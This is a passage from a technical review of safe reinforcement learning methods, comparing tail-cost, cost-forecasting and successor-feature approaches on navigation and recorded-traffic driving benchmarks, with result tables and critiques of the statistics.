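ORAC can make the worst episodes safer in navigation tasks. McCarthy and colleagues tested it on an easier version of PointGoal1, with 400 steps and a cost budget of 10. In the worst quarter of episodes, ORAC's cost averaged 10.0, about two thirds lower than SAC-Lagrangian's 31.0. Its reward was slightly lower, at 32.8 compared with 35.1.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual budget of 25 but trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as Tetteh and Fleming's main experiments. The method compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. If the two are close enough, the next update is a modified CPO step that aims to increase reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost. Neither the critic nor the policy receives any new input.

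The table gives the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes. The EVO method models the extreme end of the cost distribution. In the circle tasks, the robot earns reward for following a circular path and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region.

| Task | CPO | Sauté | EVO | SteinGate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 25.8% / 19.2 | 56.3% / 14.3 | 98.8% / 3.7 | 98.7% / 9.8 |
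| CarGoal1 | 25.7% / 22.9 | 57.5% / 17.5 | 99.7% / 3.2 | 99.8% / 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5% / 47.2 | 99.2% / 41.3 | 99.0% / 44.3 | 99.2% / 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% / 18.2 | 99.8% / 14.3 | 99.5% / 15.6 | 99.7% / 16.8 |

On PointGoal1, where none of Tetteh and Fleming's 17 policies was tail-safe, SteinGate kept almost every episode within budget and still made progress on the task, but its return was only about half that of CPO's safe episodes. On the circle tasks, SteinGate lost only 2% and 8% of the return. These results support Tetteh and Fleming's explanation better than their own comparison does, because here the return lost to safety varies among navigation tasks.

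Sauté's results suggest that agents need more than a record of past cost. With the same record and the same kind of penalty, the agent kept at least 99% of episodes within budget on the circle tasks but fewer than 60% on the goal tasks. Knowing how much budget remains helps only if the agent has learned how to avoid using it up.

Chemingui and colleagues measure how often episodes go over budget, not tail cost. SteinGate clips every over-budget cost to the same value before making its comparison, so it can't distinguish an episode with a cost of 26 from one with a cost of 500. With 1.3% of episodes over budget, the worst tenth on PointGoal1 probably averages less than 25. If the other episodes in that tenth had a cost of 15, the policy would fail Tetteh and Fleming's test only if the over-budget ones averaged more than about 92.

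### BCPPO

A second large comparison also casts doubt on how much the added information contributes. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, for 175 runs. Their method, Bachelier-Inspired Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization (BCPPO), trains five cost critics on different random subsets of the data. When the critics' predictions for an action differ, it adds a small penalty to that action's cost. The differences reflect uncertainty about the prediction, so an action with a rare but well-understood risk of disaster would not trigger the penalty.

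The table gives the return and the cost per step of the worst episode out of 20. The cost limit is 0.65 per step. QR PPO uses a quantile cost critic.

| Task | BCPPO | QR PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 17.4 / 0.17 | 10.0 / 0.35 | 18.8 / 2.01 | 25.1 / 1.70 |
| PointButton1 | 15.3 / 0.25 | 18.6 / 0.42 | 14.8 / 1.35 | 20.4 / 1.46 |
| PointPush1 | 0.72 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 1.33 | 0.31 / 1.46 |

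On average, BCPPO's worst episodes stayed within the limit, while those of the two expected-cost methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, were far over it. But on the first two tasks, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also exceeded the limit on mean cost, and their implementations came from a different software library than those of the other two methods.

In shorter runs, Hou and colleagues removed only the penalty. The agent's worst-episode cost still stayed within the limit, at 0.36 on PointButton1 and 0.55 on PointPush1, compared with 0.41 and 0.52 for the full method. On PointPush1, the agent without the penalty also earned a higher return (0.80 compared with 0.15). Ordinary control of mean cost, with a well-behaved multiplier, was therefore mainly responsible for keeping the worst episodes within the limit.

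The penalty could hardly have had a larger effect, because it is only about 0.002 times the critics' disagreement and affects the policy only when the multiplier is above zero, which was true in 14.2% of updates. The ablation is therefore evidence against this particular penalty but gives little evidence about stronger uses of uncertainty.

The gap between mean and tail was also less common than in the opening example. Of the 175 policies, 18 met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it in their worst episode. The costs were artificial, combining a penalty for large motor commands with a spike whenever the numbers in the robot's observation became large enough, and were unrelated to touching a hazard. These navigation results therefore aren't directly comparable with Tetteh and Fleming's, because the tasks differ.

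### The untested forecast

None of these comparisons includes a steps-to-cost forecast, and Mani and colleagues report no tail costs for SRPL, so its effect on the worst episodes is an open question.

Tetteh and Fleming's cost records show that violations accumulated over substantial parts of the run in the costliest navigation episodes. This suggests a difficulty for SRPL, whose forecast stops at the next violation and so doesn't show how long the robot will stay in a hazard.

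The forecast might still help indirectly. SRPL raised CPO's return on PointGoal1 while slightly lowering its cost, and agents on that task seem to have too few episodes that are both safe and productive. If the forecast makes such episodes more common, training with a limit on tail cost would have better behaviour to reinforce. An experiment could check this by adding SRPL to an agent that already penalises tail cost and measuring the cost of its worst tenth of episodes on both a goal task and a circle task.

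## Do the gains carry over to other algorithms, data and tasks?

In SRPL's original comparison, adding a steps-to-cost forecast improved both task performance and safety in all 16 combinations of algorithm and task. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the same kind of forecast to agents that drive through recorded traffic, success rate and cost both improved in only four of ten combinations.

### Five algorithms on recorded traffic

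Keswani and Bhattacharyya used two driving datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, taking only the Boston scenarios from nuPlan. For each dataset, they trained agents on 5,000 scenarios and tested them on another 1,000. A simulator replayed the scenarios with surrounding vehicles that could react to the agent. Colliding and leaving the road each incurred a cost of 2. The forecast covered 60 steps in bins of 2 steps, so the policy received 30 extra numbers.

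Each algorithm ran with and without the forecast, for 3.84 million steps and four random seeds. TRPO-PID is a PID-Lagrangian method, and P3O adds a penalty for excess cost to the policy's objective. Each cell in the table gives the result without the forecast, then with it. Success is the share of scenarios in which the vehicle reached its destination, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

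| Algorithm | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | nuPlan: success | nuPlan: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82* | 2.00 → 1.52* | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90* | 2.03 → 1.54* | 0.72 → 0.66* | 1.57 → 1.15* |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92* | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71* | 2.49 → 5.17* |
| CRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60* | 0.92 → 0.74* | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25* | 0.78 → 0.85* | 3.24 → 2.75* |

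On Waymo, the forecast raised success for four of the five algorithms and lowered cost for four. On nuPlan, only P3O improved on both measures. TRPO-PID reached its destination more often but its cost doubled, and CRPO got worse on both.

CPO is the most surprising case because it gained a lot from the forecast in the original experiments. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's limit on the size of each policy update, combined with the forecast, makes the agent too cautious in complicated traffic. Its lower cost fits this explanation, but on Waymo it left the road in 21% of scenarios, up from 16%, which is hard to attribute to caution.

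A drive can count as successful even if the car leaves the road, which is unsafe. Plain CPO succeeded in 88% of the Waymo scenarios and left the road in 16%. These figures add up to 104%, so both must have happened in at least 4% of scenarios.

### What the asterisks mean

The significance tests compare the two versions of an algorithm on the same 1,000 scenarios. For cost, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference in each scenario, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour one version. The test is two-sided, so an asterisk can mark a change for the worse. Of the 14 asterisks in the table, ten mark improvements and four deteriorations.

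Keswani and Bhattacharyya did not correct for multiple comparisons because they treated each algorithm as a separate question. If the forecast had no effect, 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce one asterisk by chance on average, which can't account for the 14 they found.

A more serious limitation is that the tests treat scenarios, not training runs, as the sample. A low p-value therefore shows only that these particular trained agents would probably also differ on new scenarios. Four seeds give little evidence about whether the difference would reappear after retraining.

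The test also ranks differences instead of averaging them, so a large drop in the mean can lack an asterisk while a smaller one has it. On nuPlan, CPO's mean cost fell by more than half without an asterisk, while PPO-Lagrangian's fell by about a quarter with one. Costs varied widely between scenarios, so a few drives with very high costs may account for much of a mean.

The reported effect sizes also need care. Keswani and Bhattacharyya define the effect size as $r = |z|/\sqrt{n}$, where $z$ is the test statistic and $n$ is the sample size, and call anything above 0.5 large. They report 0.85 for PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on Waymo. But that rate rose from 0.81 to 0.90, a net gain of 90 scenarios out of 1,000. If each scenario counts as one success or failure, $z$ can't exceed $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$, so with $n = 1{,}000$ the effect size can't exceed about 0.30. The calculation probably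 left out the scenarios in which both versions had the same outcome. If so, 0.85 means that the forecast changed the outcome in only about a tenth of the scenarios and helped in about 92% of those.

### Noisy sensors

The forecast helped more clearly when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated lidar. They tested the Waymo-trained agents on 500 scenarios at each noise level. CPO's mean cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, even at fairly low noise, while the mean cost of CPO with the forecast stayed below 3 at every level tested.

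This result is puzzling at first, because the forecasting network receives the same noisy lidar as the policy. Keswani and Bhattacharyya propose that the forecast steadies the policy's actions. They compared the policies' actions on 100 observations with and without noise, and the forecast reduced the variance of those actions by 3.5 percentage points when the noise was 1% of the sensor's range (about half a metre) and by 79.7 points when it was 10%.

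A forecast over broad time bins might change less than the raw distances, and a policy that relied on it would then react less to noise. But CPO with the forecast also covered less of its route on clean data (60% compared with 74%), so it may have had fewer chances to crash. One could separate these explanations by adding noise only to the forecasting network's input, and then only to the policy's. The experiment also used independent random errors, whereas rain or glare can distort many readings in the same direction.

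### Training on one dataset and driving on the other

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then tested the agents on the dataset they had not been trained on, without further learning. The table again shows results without and with the forecast.

| Algorithm | nuPlan to Waymo: success | nuPlan to Waymo: cost | Waymo to nuPlan: success | Waymo to nuPlan: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 0.76 → 0.72 | 2.12 → 2.63 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 2.13 → 0.86 |
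| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.75 → 0.60 | 3.49 → 1.45 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 2.85 → 1.61 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.42 → 0.69 | 2.95 → 5.43 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 9.70 → 3.25 |
| CRPO | 0.90 → 0.71 | 7.61 → 3.81 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 2.50 → 4.56 |
| P3O | 0.74 → 0.92 | 2.22 → 2.68 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 3.23 → 1.79 |

When agents trained on nuPlan were tested on Waymo, the forecast did not improve both success rate and cost for any algorithm, and it made both worse for CPO. When agents trained on Waymo were tested on nuPlan, the forecast improved both measures for CPO and TRPO-PID. CPO with the forecast even did better on nuPlan after training on Waymo than after training on nuPlan itself, which gave a success rate of 0.78 and a cost of 1.33.

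Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the asymmetry to variety in the training data. The Waymo scenarios average 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in nuPlan, and have longer routes and more intersections. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but two datasets can't show which of these differences matters.

Some of the forecast's effects are consistent within an algorithm. Across both tables, it lowers PPO-Lagrangian's cost in all four settings but also lowers its success in three. It raises TRPO-PID's success in all four but also raises its cost in three. The forecast seems to make agents trained with some algorithms more cautious and others less cautious, so a designer can't assume that a gain with one algorithm will carry over to another.

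### From PointButton1 to PointGoal1

Mani and colleagues tested transfer to a new task. They trained the forecasting network on PointButton1 and reused it on PointGoal1. They merged the sensor readings so that each lidar ray gives the distance to the nearest object and a label for its type, because the two tasks normally have different numbers of sensor inputs.

Mani and colleagues first trained a new CPO policy on PointGoal1, reusing only the forecasting network from PointButton1. With that network frozen, the agent learned faster than plain CPO and met its cost limit sooner, but its final performance was worse than that of an agent whose forecasting network had trained on PointGoal1 from the start. They attribute the gap to the two tasks' different distributions of costly states. In PointButton1, for example, pressing the wrong button incurs a cost. When the network kept learning on PointGoal1,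 the agent matched the final performance of the one trained from scratch and satisfied the constraint sooner.

They then also transferred the policy. Plain CPO learned faster with a transferred policy than from scratch. Adding a frozen forecast improved the results further, and fine-tuning the forecast gave the best learning speed and cost.

A frozen forecast also sped up learning when the cost limit changed. Mani and colleagues trained it with a limit of 10 and reused it on PointGoal1 with other limits. The forecast's labels don't depend on the limit, so changing the limit doesn't directly make the forecast wrong. It can still affect the forecast's accuracy indirectly, by changing which states the agent visits.

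These results support the claim that a forecast can be a useful starting point for a related task, but they cover only one pair of tasks, with the same robot and similar hazards. Training the forecast also requires the robot to commit violations on PointButton1 first.

### When the costs change

The definition of harm can also change while the agent's environment stays the same. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most methods fix their constraints at design time, and that these constraints can become unsafe or too strict as conditions change. According to *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), research on robustness has concentrated on reward, and how to maintain safety constraints under distribution shift is largely unexplored.

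A cost critic is poorly suited to such changes because its output combines two things, where the agent is likely to go and how much each place costs. A successor representation keeps them separate. For each state and action, it predicts the discounted number of future visits to every state $s'$ under the current policy:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s'\} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

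With too many states to list, the agent predicts the discounted sum of a vector of features $\phi$ instead. The expected cost is then this sum, known as the successor features $\psi$, multiplied by a vector of cost weights $w_C$:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w_C$$

A robot can leave its dock by a left or a right door. If it goes left, its expected discounted time is 2 steps in the kitchen, 5 in the hall and 3 in the storeroom. If it goes right, the figures are 0, 8 and 4. When only the storeroom is off limits, at a cost of 1 per step, the expected costs are 3 for the left door and 4 for the right, so the left door is safer. If the storeroom then reopens and the kitchen floor becomes wet, also at a cost of 1 per step, the expected costs become 2 and 0, so the right door is safer. To calculate the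 new costs, the robot changes only the room weights, from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0). A scalar critic stores only the 3 and the 4, which aren't enough to calculate the new costs.

If the costs never change, a perfect scalar critic also predicts 3 and 4, so the agent chooses the same door. The benefit of the richer prediction therefore depends on how often the costs change. The table shows what three kinds of agent have to relearn.

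| What changes | One critic for reward minus weighted cost | Separate reward and cost critics | Successor features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The multiplier | The whole critic | Nothing | Nothing |
| The costs | The whole critic | The cost critic | The cost weights |
| The agent's policy | The whole critic | Both critics | The successor features |
| How the environment responds | The whole critic | Both critics | The successor features |

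SafeDSR, the method in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, uses 128 learned features, so a new cost function requires 128 new weights, which it fits by ordinary regression on single-step costs. SafeDQN, the paper's baseline with a single critic for reward minus weighted cost, has to retrain about 10,900 parameters through Bellman updates.

### SafeDSR in one, two and three rooms

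The experiments use a small navigation task in which the agent moves up, down, left or right to reach a goal. The agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden area, with a budget of 5 per episode. The number of rooms determines how hard the goal is to find. The table shows how many episodes reached the goal within budget during 500,000 training steps. Each figure is an interquartile mean over ten seeds, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

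| Agent | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO | 3,057 | 3 | 0 |

SafeDSR did worse than SafeDQN and TRPO-PID in one room but was the only agent that regularly succeeded in three. Differences in exploration probably explain much of its lead over TRPO-PID and CPO. SafeDSR took at least a quarter of its actions at random throughout training, while many of the other agents got stuck in corners or ran straight through the forbidden areas. SafeDSR was also tuned on this environment, while TRPO-PID and CPO ran with default settings.

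SafeDQN is a better comparison because it explores in the same way as SafeDSR, but SafeDSR trained on larger batches, made ten updates at each training step and sampled rare costs more often. SafeDQN also did much better in two rooms when it trained for longer. The experiments didn't include a value-based agent with separate reward and cost critics, so they don't show whether SafeDSR's advantage comes from successor features or from keeping reward and cost apart.

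SafeDSR's final cost sometimes exceeded the budget. The interquartile means were 4.0 in one room, 2.8 in two and 5.8 in three. The ordinary mean in three rooms was 26.0, with a standard deviation of 63.5, because one seed had a very high cost. The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of seeds, whose outcomes matter most for safety.

### Moving the forbidden area

Another set of experiments tests the kind of adaptation SafeDSR was designed for. After training with a diamond-shaped forbidden area, the agent faced either a large square or an inverted diamond, which swapped the permitted and forbidden areas except for small connections to the start and goal. The agent first relearned only the reward and cost weights, then adjusted the multiplier, and finally retrained the whole model for 100,000 gradient steps.

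SafeDSR adapted its route to the square with only new weights. It also found a permitted route through the inverted diamond, although its original policy had learned the opposite movement pattern. Agents did better if their feature network had first been trained on random observations from the whole map. Without this, retraining the full model sometimes made performance worse, probably because the agent had no good features for areas it had avoided.

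The evidence for this adaptation is mainly plotted paths. The paper does not compare scores before and after the change because each shape makes the task easier or harder. Testing a scalar critic on the same change and map would have allowed a fair comparison, but these tests include only versions of SafeDSR. They show that the method can adapt, but the claim that it adapts faster than a scalar critic depends on the argument about what each has to relearn.

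### What new weights cannot fix

Applying new weights to the successor features gives the old policy's cost under the new rules. In the example with two doors, the left door has a cost of 2 because the old policy crosses the kitchen. If the robot could go left and then walk around the wet floor, the lowest achievable cost would be 0, but the successor features don't reflect this until the robot has learned the new behaviour.

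Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this problem on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent that kept its successor features adapted quickly when the goal moved by one cell. When the goal moved between the four corners, it averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for an ordinary value-learning agent, but it had to return to nearly random exploration after every move. With a fixed exploration rate of 30%, it learned only the first goal and timed out when the goal moved to another corner. In a safety-critical task, acting randomly just after the hazards have moved could be dangerous.

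Keeping several old policies can help. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the successor features of every stored policy to evaluate each action on the new task, then choose the action with the best combined value under any of them. If one of the robot's old policies went around the kitchen, the agent can find that route without relearning it.

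Feng and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the transferred policy can fall short of the best one. The bound grows with the difference between the old and new tasks and with errors in the stored values and the multiplier. A new task may therefore need a new multiplier as well as new cost weights. Feng and colleagues estimate the multiplier by evaluating the old policies under the new weights, which requires no training on the new task. In a four-room grid world, this led to fewer failures than fixing the multiplier at 0 or 1. Updating the estimate less often led to more failures. SafeDSR instead adjusts its multiplier during new episodes, so it may exceed the budget several times before the penalty is large enough.

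Successor features also assume that actions still have the same effects. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), only the reward function changes. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) relaxes this assumption by using the old features as a starting point for learning new ones. The robot may need to do the same for the wet kitchen. If it slips there, its predicted visits to each room are wrong, and changing the cost weights won't correct them.

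*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a predefined set of features may miss important aspects of the environment. SafeDSR learns its features but freezes them after 50,000 steps. If they don't distinguish wet floor from dry by then, the cost weights can't either. To reduce this risk, SafeDSR trains the features to reconstruct the agent's state and action as well as to predict reward and cost. In its experiments, the state is just two numbers giving a position on a map. A car's lidar and camera data would be much harder to reduce to features that make every future cost a weighted sum.
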